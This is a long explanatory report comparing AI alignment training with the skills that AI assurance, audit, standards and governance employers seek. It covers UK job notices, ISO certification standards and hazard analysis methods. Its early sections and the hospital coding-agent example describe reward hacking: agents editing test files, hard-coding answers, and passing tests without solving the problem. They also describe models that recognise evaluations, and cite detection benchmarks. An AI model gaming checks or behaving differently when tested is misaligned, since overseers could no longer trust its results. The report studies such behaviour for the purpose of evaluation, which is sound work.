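# The skills gap between AI alignment training and work in AI assurance, standards and governance

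## What alignment courses and assurance work are, and what the claimed gap is

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how far people can trust an AI system. The two fields share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but they developed separately. Alignment came out of research on machine learning and on what very capable future machines might do. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, and the practice is long established in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals.

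Newcomers often enter alignment through a short course. Some then look for work at safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute), standards bodies, audit firms or compliance teams. Critics, some of them safety engineers, say the courses prepare people badly for these jobs. They say a graduate can explain how an AI agent might come to deceive its developers but has never searched a workplace for hazards or written a document that a regulator uses to make a decision. This complaint, the claimed skills gap, combines several claims that need different evidence.

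### Why an alignment course centres on the agent

The literature defines "alignment" in many ways, some of them conflicting, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. A common definition covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour. Scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most current research aims only at behaviour.

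The reasoning behind a typical course starts with how models are trained. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to raise that score, called the reward. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can score highly without doing what they want. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a chatbot rewarded for user approval may learn to pander to users' opinions. Bengio and colleagues cite a programming case in which a model wrote "let's hack" and then produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

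Another worry is that a model may deceive its evaluators. If it can tell a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. When Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model produced so many remarks about probably being under test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment. This problem is a reason for interest in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which might reveal what its outputs don't show.

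Each step in this chain leads further into the model, with little mention of the bank or hospital that will use the system. A course built on it is agent-centric, meaning that it locates the risk mainly in the AI system's own goals and behaviour rather than in the organisation and setting that use it. This emphasis is reasonable because if a model behaves well only under test, even careful paperwork later on will rest on false evidence. But Bengio and colleagues also judge that established methods, such as monitoring and adversarial testing, could probably have prevented some recent AI incidents. They want research into the internal processes that lead organisations to leave such safeguards out. A theory of what goes wrong inside the agent is of little help with that problem.

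### What assurance, standards and governance work produce

Assurance work produces a judgement on a system. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides the work into three activities. Measuring means gathering data on how the system functions, including documents about its design and management. Evaluating means assessing risks and impacts, often against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating means giving the findings to people who must act on them, in a report or eventually a certificate. Developers and the organisations that deploy the system can do all this themselves or hire an outside firm.

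In AI, "evaluation" usually has the narrower meaning of a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations supply data for the measuring stage, where alignment and assurance overlap most, since alignment researchers and safety institutes both run them. An audit is broader. Auditors examine a system or an organisation against stated criteria and record their findings, so they may spend more time on a firm's policies than on its model.

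Engineers also distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. Assurance has to cover both, so an alignment researcher who shows that a model follows its specification would still need to establish whether that specification suits, for example, a hospital ward.

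In standards work, a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings companies, academics and others together to agree on written requirements that an assessor can check against. For an audit of bias, one standard may define "bias", another may fix how to measure it, and a third may set the acceptable result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Such requirements are hard to draft. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), an interview study of the assurance industry, reports one auditor's complaint that a company could meet some criteria in ISO's standard for managing AI by doing either almost nothing or an enormous amount.

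Governance work uses laws, regulations, company policies and institutions to settle how people make decisions about AI, such as who approves a release, who can stop one, and where an employee takes a concern. Much of its output consists of lines of responsibility, reporting routes and the names of people assigned to each duty, and most of it concerns people rather than models.

These occupations don't have firm boundaries yet. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts and found broad agreement on the purpose of assurance, but no coherent set of activities that make it up. Some interviewees insisted that "audit" has an exact regulatory meaning, while others used it as shorthand with clients. Fifteen interviews are too few to describe a whole industry, but such basic disagreement makes it hard to say exactly which skills the courses leave out.

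### One task from each side

Suppose a hospital wants to use a coding agent to maintain the program that calculates drug doses. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little supervision. The hospital is imaginary, but the example uses a real weakness in the agent.

An alignment graduate's job might be to find out whether a coding agent games its reward. Programmers check code with automated tests, which an agent can pass by writing a sound program, copying the expected answers into the code, or editing the test file. A dose calculator with copied answers would be right for every patient in the test file but could be wrong for other patients.

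*SpecBench* (2026) offers one way to catch this. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature by itself. The researchers withhold a second set of tests that combines the same features as real use would, and they treat the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. Every leading agent passed all or nearly all of the visible tests, yet gaps remained, and they grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. But an agent that tried in good faith and could not make the features work together would also show a gap, and the wider gaps among smaller models fit that explanation too.

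So the graduate has to choose a detector carefully. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three: held-out tests, a language model that judges the agent's work, and a check for edits to the test files. The judging model did very well on unambiguous cases, while held-out tests added little. This result and the one in *SpecBench* may both be right, because *EvilGenie* took its programming problems from an existing benchmark, while *SpecBench* concerns long software projects.

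Reward hacking is common when agents have an opportunity for it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven leading agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to validity cut that share by only 6.2 percentage points. The tasks used synthetic tables of data and just three families of shortcut. Because the shortcuts were planted, the figure doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary work.

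The graduate ends up with a rate and an account of the conditions that produced it. Bengio and colleagues want that account to state the system version, the test environment, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

An assurance worker at the hospital then receives the report, which gives, say, a gaming rate of 5%. That rate might be acceptable for the page that shows the canteen menu. For drug doses, the worker can't decide from the rate alone, because the decision also depends on facts that no test of the model would show. These include whether a pharmacist checks each change before it goes live, whether a nurse would notice a dose that was wrong by a tenth, whether the hospital can restore the previous day's version at three in the morning, and how much risk its managers agreed to accept before anyone saw the results. The worker has to use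 these facts to make a case that the agent is safe enough for this use in this hospital, or else refuse the release.

A clean result would not be enough to show that the model is safe, either. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. They write from the assurance side and direct the point at alignment researchers, but assurance workers also need to know about alignment. One who has never heard that models can recognise a test may take a clean result at face value and approve the release.

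### The claim in four premises

The complaint about courses becomes easier to test as an argument with four premises.

1. Employers in assurance, standards and governance need people who can analyse hazards, write safety cases, run a risk management framework and produce regulatory documents.
2. Alignment courses do not teach these skills.
3. Graduates of the courses therefore lack them.
4. The courses should teach them.

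Job descriptions and competence frameworks would be evidence of what employers need. Better evidence would come from records of what people in these posts do and which posts stay empty. A job advertisement alone is weak evidence, because employers ask for more than they expect to get. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that assurance firms report trouble finding staff with the full range of skills, but acknowledges that nobody has yet made clear which combination of skills the work requires. This supports the claim of a shortage but does not show that a particular skill, such as hazard analysis, is scarce.

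Whether courses teach a skill is the easiest point to check from syllabuses and exercises, provided the reader distinguishes a session that mentions safety cases from one in which students write a safety case and a teacher critiques it. Syllabuses cannot establish which skills graduates lack. For that, practitioners would need to mark samples of graduates' work, ideally from before and after the course, alongside work by people who never took one. The last premise, that courses should teach the skill, is a recommendation. Assessing it requires weighing how well a course would teach the skill, what it would drop to make room, and whether an employer or professional body would teach it better.

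None of the four follows from the one before. Employers may need a skill that the courses already teach. *The factory gate fallacy*, a 2026 forum essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, lists the safety skills that organisations need when they deploy AI. The list includes hazard analysis and incident response, but also evaluation design and familiarity with alignment and interpretability. This is one practitioner's view, not a survey, but if it is roughly right, part of what employers want is standard alignment material.

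It is less certain that graduates lack the skills their courses omit, because some students may already have them. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation, is by someone who had practised reliability engineering and risk assessment at ExxonMobil before turning to AI. This one example shows that such people exist, but not how many of them take alignment courses.

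Students may also learn a skill later, at work. The UK government found that assurance firms rely on in-house training for their AI auditors, which shows that people can learn the work on the job. But the firms said they did this because existing courses had little practical use for auditors and relevant training cost too much, which is close to what the critics say. A fuller syllabus would not guarantee that graduates have the skills, since a course can cover a method and still leave them unable to use it.

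Even if graduates do lack the skills, it does not follow that alignment courses should teach them. A graduate who goes into interpretability research may never need to write a regulatory document. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted assurance teams to have technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but doubted that any one person would have all three in depth. They preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists who knew a little about everything. Specialists still have to understand one another, which is a reason to teach every graduate something about assurance, though perhaps much less than the critics ask for.

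### Knowing, doing and answering for it

In this dispute, "skill" can mean knowing about a method, being able to apply it, or being accountable for the result. At the hospital, someone who knows about hazard analysis can explain what it is for. Someone who can apply it can work with the pharmacists to find the ways a wrong dose could reach a patient, well enough that an experienced analyst repeating the exercise would find no obvious omissions. The accountable person signs the release and has to explain that decision if a patient is harmed.

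Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a task to a required standard, and attending a course does not demonstrate it. The UK government makes a related distinction between professional certification, through which a person develops knowledge of a subject, and professional registration, for which an authority assesses the skills and experience the person already has. A certificate from an alignment course may show even less than professional certification does, depending on whether anyone examined the student's work.

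A course cannot make someone accountable, because accountability comes with a job. *The factory gate fallacy* cites a rule from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, that an organisation can delegate the work of managing a risk but not the accountability for it. If the hospital hired outside firms to test the coding agent and analyse the hazards, its own managers would still be accountable for the doses. The complaint that courses "do not teach safety cases" may be false of a course if assigning a reading on them counts as teaching, but true of the same course if its students must be able to write one. Even a graduate who can write one has no authority to approve a release until an employer grants it.

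## What safety institutes, standards bodies, auditors and compliance teams ask for

The first premise of the complaint, that employers need the four skills on the critics' list, is only partly true. Employers ask for knowledge of risk and regulation, but they seldom mention safety cases and rarely name hazard analysis, although some jobs involve work very close to it. Much of the evidence comes from the UK, where the government is trying to turn AI assurance into a recognised profession.

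### Research jobs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gets access to leading models before their release and shares its findings with officials and developers. Three recruitment notices for its research teams, with deadlines between March and June 2026, show what it looks for in applicants. The notices came from a web search and are not a sample of everything the Institute advertised, so they can't show how often it wants each skill.

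The job closest to what the critics have in mind is in the AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. The Institute was building a new team to work out how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it. Its list of relevant experience begins with having produced "detailed threat models, risk analyses, safety cases, or similar structured analytical work". A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and how. The experience can come from AI safety, cybersecurity, national security or another field, so a railway safety engineer's work could count too.

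A recruit might begin with one scenario, such as a model that deceives its developers while they use it inside their own company. The recruit would set out the chain of causes, the assumptions behind it and how plausible it is given what models can do now and may do soon. They would then tell the Institute's testers which tests would reveal most about whether the chain could occur. They would also study safeguards, such as monitoring, and judge which routes to harm stay plausible with those in place.

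For the hospital's coding agent, this would mean writing down every step by which a gamed software test could lead to a patient getting the wrong dose, asking the testers to try the least certain step, and working out which routes to a wrong dose the pharmacist would not catch. A hazard analyst would recognise most of this work, although the notice does not use the term "hazard analysis".

The Institute also wants deep familiarity with either cybersecurity or the alignment literature, including research on deception and power-seeking. A hazard analyst who knew neither would match only part of the list. The items are examples of expertise, and the Institute doesn't expect one applicant to have them all, so expertise in safety cases isn't strictly required either.

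The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* is a job notice for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models remain reliable when models can recognise a test or obscure their reasoning. Scientists must have done hands-on research with large language models and be able to code machine-learning experiments, read research critically and find weaknesses in a safety claim. The work could include reviewing developers' risk assessments and safety cases before a decision to deploy a model.

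Reviewing a safety case takes some of the same skill as writing one, since a reviewer has to know where such arguments tend to fail. But the Institute looks for these reviewers among people who study models, and it counts earlier training in technical AI safety, for instance through the mentoring programme MATS, in an applicant's favour.

The AI Security Institute's Societal Impacts team seems a better fit for people who study the setting as well as the model. It investigates how AI might help criminals, harm people's psychological wellbeing or undermine trust in information. Yet the skills required in the Institute's job notice *Research Engineer* are mostly technical: Python programming, experience in data engineering, machine-learning engineering or web development, and enough knowledge of machine learning to follow recent papers. Applicants also need to understand AI's effects on society,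 but the notice does not mention safety cases or hazard analysis. A notice for the research scientists who will work alongside the engineer could list different requirements.

The Institute also recruited for its Alignment Red Team, which tests models for misaligned behaviour. The essential requirements in *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* include at least one completed, substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment. Once hired, researchers may spend much of their time assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or analysing developers' assessments, although skill in risk assessment is not what gets them hired.

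The selection process suggests the same thing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical roles face one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews. A coding test would reveal little about whether someone could search a hospital for hazards. But the Institute adapts the process to each role and may well test risk modellers differently.

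The Institute advertised the risk modelling and transparency posts on the same scale, from £65,000 to £145,000, and in both an allowance for technical talent makes up about half of a mid-level salary. Nothing in the pay suggests that the Institute regards risk modelling as lesser work. There may be few such posts, however. In autumn 2026 the careers page listed no open technical roles, so even a well-prepared graduate might have to wait for the next round of hiring.

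These notices can't be generalized to other safety institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models, but it is part of an agency that develops standards and methods of measurement. The EU AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, so it probably has more need for people who can judge regulatory documents.

### What auditors need to know

A study of the skills AI auditors need provides better evidence than vacancy notices. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, worked on it with the UK government, which summarised it in its September 2025 roadmap. Every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, of regulatory and ethical compliance, and of the client's sector. Auditors also have to evaluate both an AI system's technical compliance and its wider effects on society.

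Governance auditors, who examine how an organisation manages its AI, need more of what the roadmap calls soft skills, such as leadership and strategy. Technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. At the hospital, a governance auditor might ask who can approve a change to the dose calculator and what happens when that person is on leave. A technical assessor might run the calculator on difficult cases and inspect the code that the agent wrote. An alignment graduate would have a head start in the technical work, but would still need to learn how a hospital prescribes drugs.

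The study partly supports the complaint that nobody prepares people for this work. Official occupational standards, which describe what particular jobs require, already include the skills that matter for AI audit, but they do not mention AI assurance or explain which skills an auditor has to combine. Firms also rely on in-house training because relevant courses are expensive and of little practical use to auditors.

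The roadmap does not state how many auditors or firms the researchers consulted, so it is hard to know how reliable these findings are. The categories are also broad. "Risks and mitigations" could mean anything from a full hazard analysis to maintaining a list of known problems.

The professionals Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Going pro?* agreed on the need for risk management experience alongside technical and legal knowledge. But some of them meant corporate risk management, which involves finding and reducing threats to a company's goals to limit its losses, whereas a safety engineer starts from harm to people. At the hospital, these approaches could lead to different priorities, because a rare fatal error might cost less in compensation than a month of cancelled clinics. Someone with ten years in corporate risk could therefore satisfy these interviewees without ever having worked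 out how a patient might be harmed.

Another reason interviewees valued corporate experience is that it teaches people the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and conducting one. For example, a firm that cleans a hospital's test data and then audits the results is checking its own work.

Many interviewees wanted a solid grounding in data science and statistics. One had worked with data scientists from finance, whose established methods for checking financial models proved useful for AI in other fields. One participant wanted people who know the law and can also "turn legal requirements into technical specifications". For example, if a law requires a dose calculator to be robust, a software tester can't test for that until somebody decides which unusual prescriptions it must handle and how many errors are acceptable.

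But the practitioners disagreed about how to apply this expertise to particular systems. Auditors of older predictive systems, such as a program that scores job applicants, have fairly well-established methods of looking for bias. A generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so its auditors need to design prompts and measure how much the answers vary. Agents add further difficulties, and one practitioner thought the methods for evaluating them were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Several said the most advanced models may bring new kinds of risk, including deception, which may take different expertise to evaluate.

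The 80% figure is one person's impression. But if it is even roughly right, an auditor trained on hiring software would be poorly prepared for the hospital's coding agent, and alignment knowledge could be worth more to audit firms as their clients adopt agents.

Groves and colleagues recommend that the industry separate the skills every assurance worker needs from those specific to one sector, and offer modular professional certificates. They count the ability to work with risk management processes as a general skill. They also treat communication between disciplines as a separate skill, because a lawyer who understands a legal doctrine and a programmer who understands a test may both be unable to connect the two.

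*Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), covers a panel at the institute's first AI assurance conference. Cari Miller of the Center for Inclusive Change, a US organisation, grouped the necessary skills under three "pillars" of assessment. The first was oversight, which meant examining an organisation's AI policies and processes and how it puts them into practice. An auditor can do much of this without inspecting the model itself.

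### The standard for certification bodies

One group of auditors, those who certify AI management systems, has to meet a written standard of competence. An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for it. If the hospital wanted a certificate against this standard, it would hire a certification body to audit its system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, and a national accreditation service can use it to decide whether a body is fit to issue certificates. In the UK, that service is the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which was piloting accreditation for these certificates when the government published its roadmap.

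ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) says ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for auditors' skills as well as for independence, confidentiality and the audit process. In ICAEW's wording, not the standard's, the necessary skills cover technical AI, auditing, ethics, law and regulation, and knowledge of the client and its industry. ICAEW does not expect one person to have them all, and the interviewees in *Going pro?* thought the same about assurance teams.

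This creates a narrower demand than the standard's title might suggest. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, warns that people sometimes think ISO/IEC 42006 covers every kind of AI audit, when it applies only to audits against ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate for the hospital would cover how it manages AI, not whether the dose calculator gives the right answer. The auditor would need to judge whether the hospital has a sound procedure for assessing risks and follows it. That requires some understanding of hazard analysis, but not the ability to carry one out on a drug system.

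### The people who write standards

Job advertisements would be a poor guide to the skills needed to write standards, because outside experts do much of the drafting. Mallowah and Sam De Silva, a partner at an international law firm, both have other jobs while serving on the AI committee at the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body.

Writing standards can have legal consequences. Groves and colleagues explain that the European Commission has tasked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, with turning the AI Act's broad requirements into detailed standards. Once a standard is adopted, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. A loosely worded requirement could therefore help an unsafe system reach the market.

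Some interviewees complained that existing standards let an assessor check whether a company has done an impact assessment, but not whether the assessment was good. A person drafting a better requirement has to know what a poor assessment looks like, so experience in hazard analysis would be directly useful. One interviewee expected AI standards to develop as building codes did, eventually including definitions as exact as the one for triple-pane glass.

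Some of these organisations also test products or develop ways of measuring them. BSI tests algorithms and datasets for clients, and uses a technical standard on bias to keep its measurements consistent. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's institute for measurement, leads a new Centre for AI Measurement. These jobs require statistics and measurement science more than safety engineering.

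### Compliance and governance teams

No single rule determines who in an organisation is responsible for AI assurance, according to BCS, the UK's Chartered Institute for IT. Many organisations divide the work among their risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams, so a title such as "responsible AI specialist" may describe quite different jobs at two companies.

SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, describes roles by responsibility. Engineers build and operate the AI system, building in safeguards from the start. Governance and assurance staff set the rules and risk frameworks and judge whether the system meets them, but do not build it. Independent auditors examine whether the rules and safeguards work, and take no part in designing or repairing them. SFIA also describes a role for people who redesign jobs and train staff so that an organisation can adopt AI responsibly.

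SFIA also grades responsibility on seven levels. In its examples, an engineer at level 4 may install controls to monitor a model, and a governance lead at level 5 may make sure the organisation requires them. An executive at level 6 may start a company-wide policy on AI risk, and a board member at level 7 decides how much AI risk the organisation will accept. At the hospital, the person who measures how often the agent games its tests may know as much as the person who can stop the release, but works at a lower level, and a new graduate is much more likely to get the measuring job.

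For each role, SFIA separates the tasks a person performs from the knowledge they need to work with others. For instance, governance staff should be able to interpret logs and model documentation, and auditors should understand realistic ways in which AI fails so that they can question the evidence they are given. Alignment graduates may know a good deal about such failures. But SFIA models how an organisation could divide the work and did not survey employers, so it does not show how many of them want this knowledge.

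The AI Security Institute expects to review risk assessments and safety cases from leading AI developers, so someone at those companies must write them. This is an indirect sign of demand. How much it helps graduates looking for work depends largely on whether developers hire safety engineers for the task or give it to alignment researchers already on staff.

### A list of competencies still in draft

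Employers in the UK may soon have a common description of these skills. The government promised a skills and competencies framework in its roadmap, and in June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to produce one. BCS leads the consortium, and the other founding members include UKAS, BSI, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which co-published *Going pro?*. The framework is due within the consortium's initial one-year term, along with a voluntary code of ethics and an account of the information that assurance providers need from their clients.

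At the launch, techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* also reported a shortage of people with the right mix of skills and described practitioners who were largely working out the job for themselves. techUK, the trade association for the UK technology industry, heads the consortium's industry advisory group.

In September 2026, a year after the government acknowledged that the required skills were unclear, employers still had no agreed competency framework to use when recruiting. techUK's *One year on*, which announced a meeting on 28 September, listed this among the sector's problems. techUK planned to have practitioners test the "emerging" framework against their own experience.

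BCS names cybersecurity, data science and internal audit as neighbouring fields whose frameworks the consortium should consider. The government's roadmap adds software development and privacy. Neither list includes safety engineering, the field most closely associated with hazard analysis and safety cases. Both lists give only examples, and the consortium's observers and advisers may supply what is missing. But if the finished framework stays close to the listed fields, it could omit the methods that critics want alignment courses to teach.

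The number of relevant jobs is also uncertain. The government estimates that the UK's AI assurance sector employs 12,500 people. Its roadmap counts over 524 companies in the market, while Groves and colleagues cite an estimate of around 80 that specialise in AI assurance. Most of the companies therefore also do other work, and the workforce figure probably covers a wide range of occupations, so it can't be used to count auditors or people who write safety cases.

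Growth forecasts vary widely. The government values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, more than an eighteenfold increase. The consortium's launch announcement repeats those figures, but it also quotes techUK's director of technology and innovation, who speaks of sixfold growth over the next decade. Both forecasts depend on barriers to growth coming down.

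### Laws and customers that create the work

Regulation determines much of what clients will pay an auditor to do. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies a measure called the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

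This work requires statistics and some knowledge of US civil rights law, but no hazard analysis. An interviewee in the study by Groves and colleagues objected that the measure doesn't account for a tool's accuracy. A tool could select men and women at equal rates and still choose the wrong people, and an auditor who did only what the law requires would have no reason to check for this.

The EU's AI Act creates demand for a wider set of skills. Its requirements include documentation of a system and its governance, evaluation of the system's robustness, and external validation of high-risk systems. Producing and checking such documents is one of the four skills on the critics' list, and the Act is a clear reason to hire people who have it.

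*Going pro?*, published by Groves and colleagues in July 2025, points to two proposals in the United States. The Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI Act would require both internal and external assurance. California's SB 813 would set up assessment by outside organisations certified by the state's attorney general. Both were still bills when the paper appeared, so they did not oblige anyone to hire an auditor.

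Groves and colleagues also saw governments moving towards deregulation, and expected companies to seek assurance more for commercial reasons. techUK, whose members include assurance firms, now reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. These customers may value different skills from those a bias law requires. An insurer needs to know how likely a loss is and how large it could be, so a structured analysis of what might go wrong at the hospital would be more useful than an impact ratio.

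### Do employers name the skills in dispute?

The table lists the skills each type of employer names. The entries for in-house governance teams are based on SFIA's model, and those for certification bodies on ICAEW's list.

| Employer and role | Machine learning and software | Law, standards and audit | Risk analysis or management | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, risk modelling | Hands-on experience with models is an advantage | Not named | Threat models and risk analyses, as examples of experience | An example of experience |
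| AI Security Institute, model transparency | Required | Not named | May review developers' risk assessments | May review them |
| AI Security Institute, societal impacts engineer | Required | Not named | No method named | Not named |
| Audit firms, governance roles (UK government) | Less depth than in technical roles | Regulatory and ethical compliance | Knowledge of risks and mitigations | Not named |
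| Audit firms, technical roles (UK government) | Deeper knowledge of complex systems | Regulatory and ethical compliance | Knowledge of risks and mitigations | Not named |
| Certification bodies (ICAEW) | Technical AI skills | Auditing, law and regulation | Not listed separately | Not listed |
| In-house governance teams (SFIA) | Enough to interpret technical evidence | Regulatory duties and control objectives | Risk frameworks and decisions | Not among the examples |

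The evidence of demand is strongest for risk management and regulatory work, at least if corporate risk management counts. It is much weaker for safety cases, which come up only at the AI Security Institute, mostly as something to review. The Institute's research posts usually also require machine learning or software skills.

Employers may have a use for hazard analysis even though they don't name it as a skill. The risk modelling job consists largely of tracing how harm could occur and which safeguards would stop it, but it is described in terms borrowed from cybersecurity. An applicant who searched vacancy sites for "hazard analysis" would not find that job, and graduates of a course that taught the method only under that name might not realise they qualified for it.

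Employers may also need a skill they do not know to ask for. If the hospital's managers have never seen a hazard analysis, they may advertise for someone who can test the coding agent, hire an excellent tester, and still not learn that no pharmacist checks its changes at night. The hospital arguably needs a hazard analyst, but that is a judgement about how it ought to work, and a graduate who trained as one for that reason could find that nobody was hiring.

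## Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the hazards in a system, their causes and the constraints that would prevent them. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use it to find dangers in a design before the system hurts anyone. People who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025).

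Even software that looks harmless can need a hazard analysis. Suppose the hospital keeps the coding agent away from drug doses for now and lets it maintain the program that books appointments. The agent proposes a change, runs the tests and merges the change into the live program at six in the evening, unless a human reviewer blocks it first. A mistake in this program can't give anyone an overdose, but it can prevent a patient with a suspected tumour from getting their appointment letter.

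### Losses, hazards, causes and constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as harm to something that stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose, such as a life, a spacecraft or a company's reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, for instance, the wind and the distance to the nearest city help determine whether anyone dies. The engineers can't control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard and try to prevent it.

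A cause is something that brings about the hazard, such as failed brakes or a distracted operator. Leveson and Thomas warn that beginners often list causes as hazards and then overlook other causes of the same state. If the hospital's analyst lists "the agent deletes a booking" as the hazard, nobody may ask whether a clerk could delete one too. A hazard also has to be a state that the system should never be in. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight might crash, because aircraft are meant to fly.

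A safety constraint is a condition that the system must meet to prevent a hazard. Analysts usually write one by inverting the hazard, so "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". They can also add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if aircraft fly too close together, someone must detect it in time to prevent a collision".

### Threat models, red teams and capability evaluations

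Alignment graduates may already know threat modelling, a related kind of work that the AI Security Institute wants from its risk modellers. Threat modelling often starts from an adversary, such as a thief or a deceptive model, whereas hazard analysis starts from a possible loss and doesn't need an adversary. Each can inform the other. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) takes its list of hazards from a threat model and suggests that the results of the analysis could then update the threat model.

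Red teamers attack a system to see whether its safeguards hold. This requires a system that already exists, while a hazard analyst can start from a rough design. Red teamers also look mainly for what an opponent could do, so they may miss accidents that happen when no one intends harm.

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, provide useful evidence for a hazard analysis. If they show that the agent makes more mistakes in large programs, the analyst can ask how large the appointment software is and who would notice the mistakes.

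### Two older methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one part at a time. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts list what each part has to do and the ways it could fail, called failure modes. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and, by the usual convention, the difficulty of detecting it. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and recommend action on the highest numbers first. If the appointment software might send letters to old addresses, they could score that 7 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which gives 168. A slow calendar page might score 2, 9 and 1, which gives 18.

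Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event, such as "a faulty change goes live". Analysts ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. They connect causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen and an OR gate if any one is enough. If the causes are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND gate, while at an OR gate they multiply the probabilities that each cause does *not* happen and subtract the result from 1. Suppose 2% of the agent's changes contain a serious fault and the reviewer misses one fault in ten. A serious fault goes live only if the agent introduces it and the reviewer misses it, so the probability is 0.02 × 0.1, or one change in 500.

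But the causes may not be independent. Suppose one working day in five has a release deadline, and on those days 6% of changes are faulty and the reviewer misses 40% of the faults. On other days the figures are 1% and 2.5%. If the agent makes the same number of changes every day, the daily averages are still 2% and 10%, but one change in 200 puts a serious fault into the live program. An analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate the risk by more than half, because deadlines make both failures more likely on the same days.

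The risk priority number also has a weakness, because it gives a rare fatal error that scores 10, 2 and 2 the same priority as a common nuisance that scores 2, 10 and 2.

Leveson and Thomas have a more basic objection to both methods. They accept that breaking a system into parts worked well for older electromechanical equipment, whose parts fail more or less at random. But software doesn't wear out, and it can cause an accident while doing exactly what its specification requires. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, similarly distinguish unreliable systems from unsafe ones. A printer that jams is unreliable but may harm nobody, while a program that reliably follows a bad rule may harm a patient every time.

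### The four steps of STPA

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is probably the clearest of the accidents that Leveson and Thomas use to explain why they wanted a different method. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, their sensors produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The engineers expected noise from the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The spacecraft crashed even though the sensors and the software both worked as designed.

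STPA therefore treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analysts agree on the losses, draw a boundary around the parts of the system they can influence, and list the hazards and constraints.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, a team, an organisation or a machine. Arrows pointing down show its commands, called control actions, and arrows pointing up show the feedback it receives.
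3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each control action, they look for situations in which it would lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- **The controller does not provide it.** The brakes do not engage when the aircraft lands.
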